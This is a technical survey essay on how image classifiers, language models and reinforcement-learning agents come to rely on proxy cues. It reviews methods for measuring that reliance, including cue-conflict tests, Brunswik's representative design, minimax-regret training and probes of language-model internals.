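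Comparing two versions of an edited case also holds constant the cues that nobody thought to list. This avoids a problem with regression, where the estimated effect of a listed cue includes the effects of any unlisted cue that varies with it. The tester learns nothing about the unlisted cues from this comparison, however, and needs another method to find them.

The value of the test then depends on the quality of the edit. It's easy to change a single number in a loan application, but much harder to change only one property of a photograph. Critics also object that edited cases are unnatural, so a system's response to them may reveal little about its behaviour in use. Even testers who accept artificial cases have disagreed about what their edits measure, as the research on shape and texture shows.

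### Shape against texture

In ordinary photographs, a cat's outline and the texture of its fur appear together, so an image classifier could use either. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tried to find out which one convolutional neural networks used. These were then the standard image classifiers, and those in the study were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The networks did much worse than people on silhouettes and line drawings, which have little or no texture. But networks often do badly on any picture that looks unlike their training photographs, so this result did not establish that they relied on texture.

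Geirhos and colleagues therefore used style transfer, which redraws one image with the surface patterns of another. They made 1,280 fairly natural-looking pictures in which shape and texture disagreed, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and then chose one of 16 categories, and the networks classified the same pictures. Among responses that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, a widely used network, chose it 22.1% of the time, and three other networks chose it between 17.2% and 42.9% of the time.

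The networks' preference for texture depended on the images they were trained on. Texture was a highly valid cue in ImageNet. Even a network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right label among its top five predictions for 70% of the photographs. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every photograph in ImageNet in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which removed most of texture's validity. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures classified by shape in 81% of the cases where shape and texture conflicted.

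Geirhos and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that many of the blended pictures seemed hard for both people and networks to recognize. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, argue that this undermines the measure of preference. If a picture combines a clear elephant texture with an unrecognizable keyboard shape, the answer "elephant" doesn't show that a network prefers texture to shape. Kim and colleagues asked people to identify the cues in the original pictures and measured how well they agreed, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was .73 for shape but only .29 for texture.

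They also object to how the test is scored. The score is a ratio, so a network that recognizes 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same result as one that recognizes 80% and 20%. A network can therefore seem to use shape more just because it recognizes fewer textures. The test also ignores answers outside its categories. If a network's best guess is "rabbit" and its next is "cat", it counts as having answered "cat" when rabbits aren't on the list. When all of ImageNet's categories were allowed, the top answers of convolutional networks matched the shape in about 4% of the blended pictures and the texture in 21%.

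Kim and colleagues' replacement, REFINED-BIAS, presents shape and texture in pure form instead of blending them. Its 6,000 images come from ten categories that people recognize mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten mainly by texture, such as strawberries. Each cue gets its own sensitivity score, the average of 1/r, where r is the correct label's position in the network's full ranking, so a correct label earns 1 in first place and .5 in second. People agreed much better about these images (.98 for shape and .80 for texture), and convolutional networks got 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures right. A standard ResNet-50 showed almost no preference, with a relative texture score of .49, compared with .77 on the older pictures.

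This makes the cues recognizable but removes the conflict between them. A network that can recognize hourglasses by shape and strawberries by texture can use both cues, but it might still consistently follow one when they disagree. Kim and colleagues also judged their benchmark partly by whether it showed the effects they expected from various training methods, so its agreement with those expectations is not independent evidence for them.

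Another approach is to damage one cue in an ordinary photograph and measure how much accuracy falls. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, point out that this measures something different from a conflict test. A network might never follow a cue when it conflicts with another, yet still use it heavily in ordinary recognition. Earlier experiments had found that convolutional networks lost more accuracy when researchers disrupted shape than when they suppressed texture, which suggested that the networks relied more on shape after all. But the edit that disrupted shape may have destroyed more information than the one that suppressed texture.

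Jiang and colleagues tried to measure damage to texture and damage to shape on one scale. They described each image with a fixed set of simple measurements, none taken from the networks under test, and calculated J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. They defined the damage done by an edit as 1 − J_edited / J_original. They blurred images to suppress texture and warped them to disrupt shape. At similar levels of damage, all five convolutional networks kept less accuracy under blurring than under warping, which suggests that they relied more on texture. That conclusion holds only if the simple measurements lose information at about the same rate as the features a network could use, and a different pair of edits might change the result.

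### Recognizing a cue and using it

Text is easier to edit cleanly, because an experimenter can swap two facts and leave everything else unchanged. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) did this in *What Counts as Evidence?*, testing 13 language models on a benchmark of 500 invented scenarios. In the most relevant test, two observers disagree about something, such as where an object is or when an event will happen. One observer was right in 7 of 8 earlier reports, and the other in 4 of 8.

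Each model received two separate requests. One asked which observer had the better record, and the other asked which of two states, A or B, the evidence supported. Zhang and colleagues then exchanged the observers' records and repeated the requests. They measured the effect of the records on the model's choice as

Δ = Pr(B | B's observer has the better record) − Pr(B | A's observer has the better record)

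A model that always favoured the better record would score 100 percentage points, and one whose choices did not depend on the records would score 0. The table gives results for some of the models on the 300 most closely matched scenarios. It also gives the effects of two other cues: whether reports came from independent observations and when the reported events took place.

| Model | Identified the better record (%) | Effect of swapping records (points) | Effect of independence (points) | Effect of event time (points) |
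|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 44.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 6.3 | 70.2 | 68.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8 | 33.0 | 55.0 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0 | 73.0 | 18.3 | 58.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0 | 88.3 | 26.9 | 87.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.7 | 99.8 |

All six models almost always identified the better record. But swapping the records made no difference to Qwen3.8-27B's choices, while GPT-6 Sol's reversed completely. The weak effects can't be explained by models failing to recognise the better record. For the related model Qwen3.5-27B, the effect was 0.67 points overall and 0.68 in scenarios where it had identified the better record both times. When a trusted record settled which state was true, all six models chose correctly at least 96% of the time, so a test of only these cases would not have revealed the differences between the models.

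Zhang and colleagues treated neither answer as correct when the conflict was unresolved. A stronger response to a cue isn't always better, but following the observer with the better record seems sensible here. If A and B are equally likely at the start, a report from an observer who is right half the time adds no information, while a report from one who is right seven-eighths of the time makes the reported state seven-eighths likely.

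The size of these effects also depends on how the experimenter presents the evidence. Zhang and colleagues altered the prompts given to three Qwen models without adding evidence. Restating the relevant facts raised the effect of swapping records from 1.0 to 25.6 points in Qwen3.5-27B. Organizing those facts by source made little further difference, but adding a general rule for weighing evidence raised the effect to 64.4 points. In the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the effect never exceeded 0.6 points.

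Padding the prompt with irrelevant material cut the effect of report order on Qwen3.5-27B's choices from 41.8 to 16.0 points. Reliance on a cue also depended on the other cues in the scenario. The independence of the evidence had almost no effect on GPT-6 Sol in the scenarios behind the table, but the effect was 42.3 points in a test where two speakers drew on either one shared observation or two separate ones. A measurement of reliance therefore applies to a model given a particular kind of prompt, and a tester who tries only one prompt could easily mistake the result for a fixed trait of the model.

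### From reliance to predicted error

Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, used measured reliance to predict which systems would fail under new conditions. They studied vision-language models, which take an image and a question and reply in text. Their main tests asked only questions of the form "is there a [object]?" Some models report objects that a scene suggests but doesn't contain, such as a remote control in a living room. Across 18 models, the ranking by error on questions about random objects correlated at −.15 with the ranking by how often models reported suggested objects that were absent. A single leaderboard would therefore be a poor guide for someone whose questions were mostly about suggested objects.

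Their score, Shift-Reliance Alignment or SRA, predicts a model's error in a new setting as

predicted error = source error + Σⱼ (reliance on cue j × proportion of cases in which cue j misleads)

Source error is the model's error on a set of labelled questions where no cue misleads. For one cue, the formula follows from taking an average. Suppose a model's error rate is E₀ when the cue doesn't mislead and E₁ when it does, and the cue misleads in a proportion d of cases. The overall error is then (1 − d)E₀ + dE₁, which equals E₀ + d(E₁ − E₀). Reliance is an estimate of the difference E₁ − E₀. With several cues, the formula adds a term for each, which assumes the cues don't interact. In experiments on bird photographs, the loss of accuracy from several misleading cues at once was usually smaller than this sum, and differed from it by .14 on average.

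To measure reliance on scene context, Mohammad and Younis took 100 labelled photographs and used software to erase an object and fill in the gap, leaving the things that normally accompany it. They then asked whether the erased object was present. A wrong "yes" might mean that the scene had misled the model, but it could also mean that the repair had confused the model or that it tended to say yes to everything. They therefore asked about an unrelated absent object in the same edited photograph and subtracted that error:

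reliance = error after the misleading edit − error under the matched control

For written text, the misleading edit added a sentence denying that a visible object was there, and the control added one that agreed with the picture. For two of the models, Mohammad and Younis also made placebo edits, which shifted the answers only about a tenth as much as erasing the object did.

If predicted error is plotted against the proportion of misleading cases, each model has a straight line. The line starts at the model's source error and has a slope equal to its reliance. For two models, A and B, the lines meet at

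d* = (source error of B − source error of A) / (reliance of A − reliance of B)

In one of the bird experiments, a unit of shift towards misleading cues added .31 to the predicted error of Qwen2.5-VL-3B but only .04 to that of LLaVA-1.5-7B. If, for illustration, Qwen's source error were .10 and LLaVA's were .20, their predicted errors would be equal at a shift of .10/.27, or about .37. Qwen would be the better choice below that point and LLaVA above it, so no fixed ranking of the two would be right for every shift. In the experiment itself, SRA selected LLaVA, which had an actual error of .488, compared with .538 for Qwen.

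The formula also needs the proportion of cases in which each cue misleads. Mohammad and Younis estimated this with a separate detector, without running any of the candidate models on the new images. In the simplest version, the detector flags a proportion q of the questions. If it flags a proportion s of the misleading ones and wrongly flags a proportion f of the rest, the corrected estimate is

d = (q − f) / (s − f)

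Finding s and f took 650 to 1,200 labelled items from the same collection of photographs. The correction can also magnify small errors. On COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, s was .377 and f was .213, so an error in q became about six times as large in d. In six test sets where the true proportion was .80, the estimates ranged from .59 to 1.00.

Reliance did predict some failures in realistic images. Mohammad and Younis pasted words onto photographs to measure reliance, or how easily the words misled each model. They then compared the results with the models' errors on an existing set of photographs of objects with handwritten stickers naming something else. Across nine models not used to design the reliance score, it had a rank correlation of .93 with how much the real stickers increased false reports. Across all 30 candidate models, the correlation was .76.

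The strongest evidence for SRA comes from tests whose results Mohammad and Younis predicted in advance. They used new images from Objects365 and OpenImages to make eight test sets of 200 questions, in which scene context was misleading 80% of the time. On all eight, SRA selected Qwen2.5-VL-7B, while choosing the model with the lowest source error led to InternVL3-14B. Selecting by SRA instead of source error reduced the average error from 30.4% to 18.8%, a difference of 11.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.7 to 13.6).

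They had also predicted an improvement on new COCO images but didn't find one. The model chosen by SRA had an error of 6.4%, and the one chosen by source error had 6.6%, a difference well within the margin of error. This seems to be because COCO's misleading questions were easy. All 21 candidates answered about 70% of them correctly, compared with 31% on OpenImages and 35% to 41% on Objects365. The formula counts every question with a misleading cue equally, however tempting the wrong answer is. For the new COCO images it predicted an average error of 35.2%, but the actual average was 7.7%. SRA may therefore rank models usefully even when its predicted error rates are far too high.

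The eight successful selections were all the same choice between the same two models, repeated on different images. Always picking the model with the fewest false reports on the hardest part of POPE, an existing test for reports of absent objects, would also have selected Qwen2.5-VL-7B. But this much simpler rule did worse over a wider range of 78 test sets, where its choices had an average error 4.4 points above the best candidate's, compared with 2.2 points for SRA. In the main collection of 87 test sets, SRA and selection by source error picked different models 29 times, and SRA's pick had the lower error in 27 of those cases. When Mohammad and Younis removed Qwen2.5-VL-7B from the candidates, SRA still lowered the error in 26 of those 29 cases, so its success didn't depend on one unusually good model.

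Mohammad and Younis also released CueDial, a benchmark that varies the share of questions on which a cue misleads, from none to half, while keeping "yes" and "no" answers equally common. It includes saved answers from 40 models, so other researchers can test model-selection methods without rerunning the models. When pasted text denied that a visible object was there, the models it misled remained confident in their wrong answers. Some methods that select a model by its confidence therefore chose models more than 40 points worse than the best available, while SRA stayed within 3 points. On the sticker photographs, however, SRA did no better than source error, and with misleading scenes, methods that ran every candidate on the new images did better than SRA on three of the four collections.

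SRA requires someone to name the cues in advance, or at least annotations that show which objects often occur together. A cue that nobody named contributes nothing to the predicted error. SRA also needs labelled items. With 650 labelled questions drawn from the test conditions, choosing the model with the fewest errors came within 0.4 points of SRA on OpenImages and Objects365. On COCO, as few as 100 such questions were enough for this method to do better than SRA. SRA's advantage is that one calibrated detector can serve many test sets from the same collection, even if they differ in how often the cue misleads.

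The measurements also transfer less widely than a name like "reliance on text" might suggest. Results depended on wording and layout, and six models changed their answers about twice as often under a new design of pasted text as predicted from a single earlier design. Models that relied heavily on sentences denying an object tended to be less affected by stickers naming the wrong object, with a rank correlation of −.50. Mohammad and Younis also measured reliance with yes-or-no questions, then asked models to name the object in different photographs in their own words. Reliance in the two tasks had a correlation of −.02.

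## The view that tests must sample the conditions of use

Mohammad and Younis measured a model's reliance on a cue with yes-or-no questions, and the result barely predicted how far the same cue would mislead the model when it had to name an object. Brunswik would probably have expected this. He argued that an experiment supports conclusions only about the kinds of situation it samples, and that psychologists who arranged cues for their own convenience were studying an environment they had made. His alternative was representative design, in which testers draw cases from the environment their conclusions will apply to and leave the correlations between cues as they find them.

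### Tying and untying

In the classic Galton bar experiment, people compare the lengths of two lines at the same distance from the eye. The longer line also casts the longer image on the retina, so physical and retinal size have a correlation of 1, and the experimenter can't tell from people's answers which one they are responding to. Brunswik called this artificial tying. Outside the laboratory, the larger of two objects often casts the smaller image, as when a cup on the desk casts a larger image than a tree across the valley.

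An experimenter can instead place the lines at different distances, so that lines of equal length cast unequal images. Brunswik considered this an improvement, but in his example one line was always six times as far away as the other, and the results still depended on that arbitrary ratio.

The opposite interference is untying, which removes a correlation that exists outside the experiment. For a study of how people judge character from photographs, Brunswik had the soldiers in the pictures wear identical clothes and adopt the same posture. This kept clothing from influencing the judges, but it also removed any connection between how the men usually dressed and what they were like. Factorial designs, which combine every level of each variable with every level of the others, untie all the variables at once. One experiment on rats pulling strings combined three levels of each of five variables,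 such as the length of the string and the time since feeding, and used one rat for each of the 243 combinations. Slovic also untied his variables, by inventing companies whose 11 financial facts were uncorrelated.

CoinRun involves both kinds of interference, since the training levels tied the coin to the end of the level and the test levels untied them by placing the coin at random. By Brunswik's standard, neither set of levels shows how often the agent would fail in use. The agent that Armstrong and colleagues retrained missed about 41% of the displaced coins. If it succeeded on all other levels, it would fail about 0.4% of the time if the coin were displaced in 1% of the levels it met in use, and about 20% of the time if the coin were displaced in half of them. The test with displaced coins reveals the agent's reliance on location, but estimating its failure rate in use requires a sample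 of the levels it would meet there.

Brunswik illustrated the problem with a depth perception test given to recruits during the Second World War. The recruits adjusted two or three rods until the rods seemed equally far away. The apparatus removed almost every cue to depth except the difference between the two eyes' views. The scores had no appreciable correlation with how well flyers judged depth in tasks such as landing an aeroplane, where many other cues are available.

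Brunswik also accused psychologists of a double standard, because they sampled people carefully and situations hardly at all. In a 1918 study of whether people can judge intelligence from photographs, 63 judges looked at pictures of 12 children. In another case, reported in a newspaper, a crowd tried to tell a railroad president from a "feeble-minded" criminal, so there were only two people to judge. He thought psychologists should if anything sample situations more carefully than people, since people are probably more alike than situations are. The ten training runs in CoinRun have a similar weakness, because they all used the same rule for placing the coin.

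Brunswik's own attempt at a fully representative study, in 1944, followed one student for four weeks. An experimenter interrupted her at random intervals and, as Hoffrage and Hertwig recount, asked which object was most conspicuous to her at that moment. She and the experimenter separately estimated its size, and then the experimenter measured it. The experimenter's estimates correlated .993 with the measured sizes. The wide range of sizes helps explain this high correlation. The largest extent was about 100,000 times the smallest, and over such a range even an estimate three times too large barely lowers the correlation. Brunswik admitted that the study took an almost inordinate amount of time.

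He also conceded that he had not precisely defined the population of situations he was sampling. Defining that population is harder for a system that nobody has used yet, since testers have to guess its conditions of use.

### What changes when the sample is representative

Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004), in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*, asked whether the choice of design affects results. They first found that Brunswik's followers seldom did what he recommended. Of 42 policy-capturing studies in his tradition that used invented cases, 79% combined the cues factorially, compared with 77% outside it. None of the 42 removed unrealistic combinations.

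Dhami and colleagues found only nine studies that captured people's judgment policies with both representative and unrepresentative cases. Six reported some difference and three reported none. In one, seven livestock experts appeared to use between nine and 11 cues when they rated pigs described on paper, but fewer than three when they rated pigs in photographs. This contrast is weaker than it seems, because there were 64 pigs on paper and only eight in photographs, and a regression on eight cases can hardly detect 11 weights. In another study, business students gave two cues different weights when the correlations in the car descriptions were more plausible, yet both sets of weights predicted their later ratings equally well. The flat maximum would explain this, since quite different weights can give similar predictions.

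The evidence from research on overconfidence is much stronger. Psychologists had often asked people questions such as which of two cities has more inhabitants, and how sure they were of their answers. When people said they were 100% certain, they were right only about 80% of the time. In 1991 Gerd Gigerenzer, Ulrich Hoffrage and Heinz Kleinbölting suggested that this gap came from the choice of questions. Suppose someone's only cue is whether a city has one of the world's busiest airports, which picks out the larger of two big American cities 60% of the time. On randomly chosen pairs, a person who follows this cue and reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated. But an experimenter who likes surprising questions may choose many pairs such as Atlanta and Baltimore, where the cue pointed to the wrong city, and the same person will then look overconfident.

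Gigerenzer and colleagues tested this with German cities. On randomly sampled pairs, people answered 71.7% of the questions correctly and had an average confidence of 70.8%. On a selected set of general-knowledge questions they answered 52.9% correctly, with an average confidence of 66.7%. A later review of 130 data sets by other researchers also found overconfidence close to zero, on average, with representative questions, even after allowing for difficulty. (Hoffrage was an author of both the 1991 experiment and the 2004 review.)

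Hindsight bias, the tendency to believe after learning an answer that one would have known it anyway, showed a similar pattern. In one experiment, 14 of 20 people showed the bias on selected questions, compared with only 3 of 20 on representative ones.

Tests built from distinguishing cases are open to the same error. They deliberately select exceptions to a cue, so their failure rates overstate how often a system will fail where exceptions are uncommon. They can still correctly measure how much the system relies on the cue. Whether a sample is representative also depends on what it is meant to represent. A random draw from a list of German cities represents that list, but it may not represent the questions people face in daily life. *The challenge of representative design in psychology and economics* (2005) extends the criticism to economics, where researchers often test theories in deliberately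 abstract settings and the results may not generalize to concrete ones.

Sampling real cases does not help much if they all come from one part of the environment. Stephen Broomell, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, summarized his work on this in a newsletter of the Brunswik Society (2020). He considers judgments about things too large for anyone to observe directly, such as the average temperature of an American state at a given moment. A resident has only local readings, which agree with one another. Broomell theorizes that people take this agreement as a sign of reliability, so they become more confident even though the readings are weak evidence about the rest of the state.

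Suppose, using invented numbers, that towns differ from the state average with a standard deviation of 5 degrees, and thermometers within a town differ from the town's average with a standard deviation of 1 degree. Someone who averages 25 readings from one town and looks only at how well they agree would calculate a standard error of 0.2 degrees. The real standard error for estimating the state average is about 5 degrees. One reading from each of 25 towns would disagree much more, but their average would have a standard error of about 1 degree.

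Broomell and colleagues also asked residents of the southeastern United States when tornadoes were likely. Compared with experts, the residents overestimated the risk in summer and underestimated it in winter and at night. This fits the theory, although people could make the same mistakes without being overconfident. Testing a learned system on thousands of cases from one source is like reading 25 thermometers in one town. A proxy that holds throughout that source will produce consistent successes and look dependable, and adding cases from the same source will make it look more so.

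Recent language models often suspect that they are being tested, so the test setting can itself be a cue.

### The shortage of distinguishing cases

The main objection to representative testing is that even a faithful sample of the conditions of use can fail to show whether a system follows the target or a proxy. If the two nearly always agree in use, they will nearly always agree in the sample. Suppose they require different responses in 1 case in 1,000. The chance that 500 randomly drawn cases include no such case is .999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. So more often than not, a system that always follows the proxy would produce the same test results as one that always follows the target.

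| Rate of distinguishing cases | Chance that 500 cases contain none | Cases needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.7% | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 61% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | about 30,000 |

A single distinguishing case would also give a poor estimate of how much the system relies on the cue, so useful samples must be even larger. A defender of representative design can reply that a clean result on 500 cases still suggests that the error rate under those conditions is probably below 0.6%. That may be good enough for a system that recommends films. But a system with an error rate of 0.1% would fail 1,000 times in a million cases, and a shift in conditions could make the distinguishing cases common.

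Dhami and colleagues describe an example of this problem, a 1999 experiment by Jörg Rieskamp and Hoffrage on which of eight strategies people use to pick the most profitable of four companies. When the companies were drawn at random, any two strategies agreed on average 92% of the time, and each strategy predicted between 79% and 83% of people's choices. The researchers then selected groups of companies on which the strategies disagreed more often. Average agreement fell to 50%, and the strategies now predicted between 33% and 66% of choices. People mostly seemed to weigh several cues when they had time and to rely on the most important cue when they were rushed. The researchers could not have learned this from the representative sample, but if they had used only the selected one, they would have judged every strategy much worse at predicting people's choices than it ordinarily is.

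Some cases that distinguish between theories are even rarer. To compare theories about how groups share information, researchers use situations in which the members' combined information favours a choice that none of them would make alone. In a simulation, only 456 of 300,000 random situations met this condition.

McClelland (1999), in *Representative and Efficient Designs*, explains the shortage geometrically. If two positively correlated cues are plotted against each other, most cases lie near the diagonal where both are high or both are low, and judges who weight the cues differently still respond similarly to them. The informative cases lie far out on the other diagonal, where one cue is high and the other low. The more redundant the cues, the fewer such cases there are, which is why regression estimated the weights so poorly in the earlier two-cue example.

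McClelland's example is a graduate admissions committee. Its members will probably agree about an applicant with high test scores and high grades, but they are more likely to differ over one with excellent scores and mediocre grades. The most efficient test case would have perfect scores and a grade average of zero, but no such applicant exists, and experts shown absurd cases may stop taking the task seriously. McClelland therefore recommends adding plausible extreme cases to a smaller representative sample.

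The tester can then weight the results to estimate what a representative sample would have shown. Suppose distinguishing cases occur once in 1,000 and the tester makes them half of the sample. Each one should count as .002 of a case in the estimated error rate, and each ordinary case as 1.998. If a system fails on 40% of the distinguishing cases, those failures add only .04 percentage points to its estimated error rate. The tester learns both how strongly the system relies on the proxy and how much error that reliance currently causes.

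Setting the weights requires an estimate of how often the cues separate in use. Researchers can estimate this without running the system by counting cases in the environment. Brunswik regarded such "research without a subject" as a proper part of psychology. Mohammad and Younis combined the two quantities in a similar way, which worked on eight new test sets but not on COCO. However, the frequency may change over time, making the estimate inaccurate.

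Another, more basic argument for artificial conditions is that ordinary use can't show whether a system is following its target or a proxy that matches it. Biologists who study daily rhythms faced a similar problem. When an animal's internal clock matches the length of the day, watching the animal in its usual surroundings can't separate the effects of the clock from those of daylight, so the biologists had to move animals into artificial settings.

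### Training on the cases with the most regret

Rare distinguishing cases cause trouble in training too, because mistakes on them hardly affect the average score. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied a way of training that searches for such cases without being told what the proxy is. It is based on regret, the difference between the best possible result in a level and the result that the agent gets:

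regret(π, θ) = max over π′ of V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

Here θ is a level, π is the agent's policy, π′ ranges over all possible policies, and V is the expected reward, with later rewards counting for less.

A mouse that always runs to the corner of a maze has zero regret when the cheese is there. When the cheese is elsewhere, its regret is high because another policy would have collected the reward it missed. When walls make the cheese unreachable, its regret is zero again because no policy could collect the reward. Searching for high regret therefore works better than searching for low reward, which could fill training with impossible mazes.

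Ordinary training optimizes for average reward over a fixed mixture of levels. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in that mixture, and let rewards run from 0 to 1. A policy that follows the proxy perfectly loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most α. Real training stops at a policy that is only approximately optimal. If it can stop at any policy within ε of the best average, and α is no larger than ε, then it can stop at one that pursues the proxy. The proof shows only that average reward is not enough to rule this policy out, not that training will produce it.

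Minimax regret training instead seeks the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. A second algorithm, the adversary, picks the levels where the current policy has the most regret, and the agent trains on those. As long as the mouse ignores cheese outside the corner, the adversary can keep supplying mazes with cheese elsewhere, however rare they were originally. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the minimax optimum is also within ε of the best possible average reward on any mixture of levels in the space. The basic proof assumes that the agent can observe the whole level and that the adversary always finds the worst case.

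They tested the idea in three small grid worlds, using training mixtures in which distinguishing levels made up none, all, or between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 of the levels. They measured the agents' average reward on 256 distinguishing levels. The last column gives the approximate share of distinguishing levels at which ordinary training began to produce the intended behaviour.

| Environment | Target | Proxy | Share needed by ordinary training |
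|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | reach the cheese | reach the top left corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | reach the cheese | reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and chests | open chests | collect keys | 10% |

Langosco and colleagues had needed only 2% of levels with displaced coins in CoinRun, so the necessary share evidently depends on the task.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared ordinary training with two kinds of adversary. One, robust prioritized level replay, samples levels from the training mixture, stores those with high estimated regret and reuses them. The other, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to stored levels, so it can produce many variations on a useful one. In the main experiments, these edits never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. In the corner maze, ordinary training needed distinguishing levels to make up 10% of the mixture, while every version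 of the regret-based training worked with 1% and some worked with fewer.

ACCEL with the exact maximum reward for each level gave the best results. It produced the intended behaviour in all three environments at every share of distinguishing levels above zero, including 1 in 100,000. At that rate, a million generated levels would contain about ten distinguishing ones, but an adversary that detects their high regret can store and reuse them.

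The exact calculation depended on a purpose-built program that solved each maze, which designers would rarely have for a realistic task. The more practical version estimated the best possible reward in each level from the highest reward the agent had ever obtained there. This worked badly in Keys and Chests because the distinguishing levels had ten keys and only three chests, so the agent was unlikely to do well in them by chance. If it never did well, the estimate of the best possible reward stayed too low, and so did the estimated regret. As a result, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. The method usually failed with the other adversaries too if the share of distinguishing levels was low enough.

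When the mixture contained no distinguishing levels, the adversary had none to store. ACCEL could still prevent misgeneralization if its edits could create distinguishing levels, for example by moving the cheese out of the corner. The choice of edits therefore matters, although designers need not know in advance which edit will expose a proxy.

This training partly removes the need for Brunswik's kind of sampling. Its guarantee holds for any mixture of levels, so designers need not know how often the cheese will be away from the corner. But the adversary must still be able to reach levels that match the conditions of use, and the reward must be correct on those levels. If every maze the adversary can reach has its cheese in the corner, it cannot find a level where a mouse that always runs to the corner has any regret.

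## The view that one must examine what the system represents and what it uses

Researchers who study the insides of neural networks would look for the mouse's goal in the computation behind its behaviour. Psychologists have to infer a person's cue utilization from responses, but in a network a researcher can record every internal state, change one of them and repeat the computation. If the network represents the cheese and the corner separately, the researcher can change one representation and test whether the behaviour depends on it, even when no available maze has the cheese away from the corner.

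Examining a system's internals may also explain a failure when its behaviour fits more than one cause. A system may follow the wrong cue because it doesn't represent the right one, or because it represents the right one but gives it no weight. In the second case, a small correction to how the system uses its information might fix the failure.

### Having knowledge and applying it

In 1972 Kenneth Hammond and David Summers argued that people can know how cues relate to a target and still apply that knowledge badly. In the lens model equation, they used G to measure knowledge and R_s to measure control over its use.

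A 1965 experiment in Holzworth's bibliography shows how to separate the effects of wrong weights and inconsistency. Peterson, Hammond and Summers had 57 people predict a value from three cues over 200 trials. Their predictions correlated about .73 with the target, while the best possible weights would have given .83. Their consistency, R_s, was about .90. Their predictions correlated about .85 with the optimal ones, and since this correlation is the product of G and R_s, G, the match between their weights and the best ones, was about .94. Achievement would have been about .75 if only their weights had been perfect, and about .78 if only their consistency had been. Inconsistency therefore seems to have lowered achievement slightly more than wrong weights did.

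G and R_s are both still estimated from the judge's responses. If a judge gives no weight to a valid cue, the regression looks the same whether the judge missed the cue or noticed it and disregarded it. In 1995, the personality psychologist David Funder separated these possibilities in an account of how people judge one another, treating detecting a cue and using it as different steps.

### Two lenses in series

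Laubrock applied Funder's distinction to language models in November 2026 by splitting the judge's side of the lens model into two lenses. In the first, encoding, a model turns the cues in a text into internal states. In the second, readout, it turns those states into an answer.

A language model breaks a prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each of its several dozen layers computes a state, a long list of numbers, for every token. A token's state can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones, and the answer comes from the last token's state. When a question follows a text, information about the text can therefore reach the answer only through the tokens after the text.

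Laubrock tested six open-weight base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters on telling AI-written German texts from human ones. The models were two sizes of Gemma 3, plus Qwen3, OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus 1.5. Each also had a post-trained version, which its developers had trained further to act as an assistant. The texts were 300 chat messages cut to 25 words, 103 segments of local newspaper articles and 238 summaries of textbook chapters. The human chat messages came from students and had never appeared in print or online, so the models could not have memorized them.

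Laubrock scored each answer as the log probability of "AI" minus that of "human", and summarized the scores as

d′ = √2 · z(AUC)

AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, and z converts that chance into a position on the standard normal curve. A d′ of 0 is no better than guessing, and a negative d′ means human texts tend to score higher than AI texts. A d′ of 1.35 corresponds to an AUC of about .83.

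Laubrock trained probes to find out what the models encoded. A probe is a simple classifier, here a logistic regression, that learns from labelled examples to predict the right answer from a model's internal state. On texts from sources left out of the probes' training, the median d′ was 1.35 for chats, 2.66 for newspaper segments and 3.70 for textbook summaries. With shuffled labels, the probes fell to chance, so they had not simply memorized the texts.

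The models' own answers were much worse. With the same plain prompt, the post-trained Gemma 3 12B had a d′ of −0.81 on the chats, and the post-trained Qwen3 had −1.01 on the newspaper segments. Post-training lowered d′ in 14 of 18 comparisons, and by 0.34 on average across the six models. Many models gave nearly every text the same answer, but that bias can't explain a negative d′, because it moves all the scores together without changing their order.

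Laubrock applied the lens model equation to the chats, using 34 properties of the text as cues. The probes had a G between .69 and .78, whereas the four post-trained models described earlier had negative values. This contrast makes the probes look more informative than they are. Laubrock trained them on the truth, so a successful probe was bound to weight the cues roughly as the environment did. A classifier that used only word frequencies, with no language model, reached a d′ of 1.73 on the chats. The probes therefore show that the models' states still contained valid cues, but these were mostly ordinary differences in vocabulary and style.

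### A stereotype that may have expired

Laubrock suggests that the four post-trained models that treated formal style as a sign of AI authorship had learned an outdated stereotype. Earlier AI assistants wrote formally and elaborately, and many people have described AI writing that way, but current models do not write like this when they imitate a private group chat. If Laubrock is right, the models kept using a cue after it had stopped being valid, and the error will change with each new generation of models.

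This is a conjecture, and some of Laubrock's results fit it poorly. In the textbook summaries, the AI texts really were more formal than the human ones, so a model that followed the stereotype should have done well, but post-training lowered d′ there in five of the six models. Other cues may have mattered more in those texts, but Laubrock did not run the lens analysis on them. OLMo 2 is another exception, because its G on the chats was +.37 after further training. The analysis is also correlational, so it can't show which of the 34 properties affected the answers.

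### Locating the fault with transplants

A probe can reveal a gap between what a model encodes and what it answers, but not where in the network the gap arises. To look for the source, Laubrock used two kinds of transplant between a base model and the same model after supervised fine-tuning, the stage of post-training in which a model learns to imitate example dialogues.

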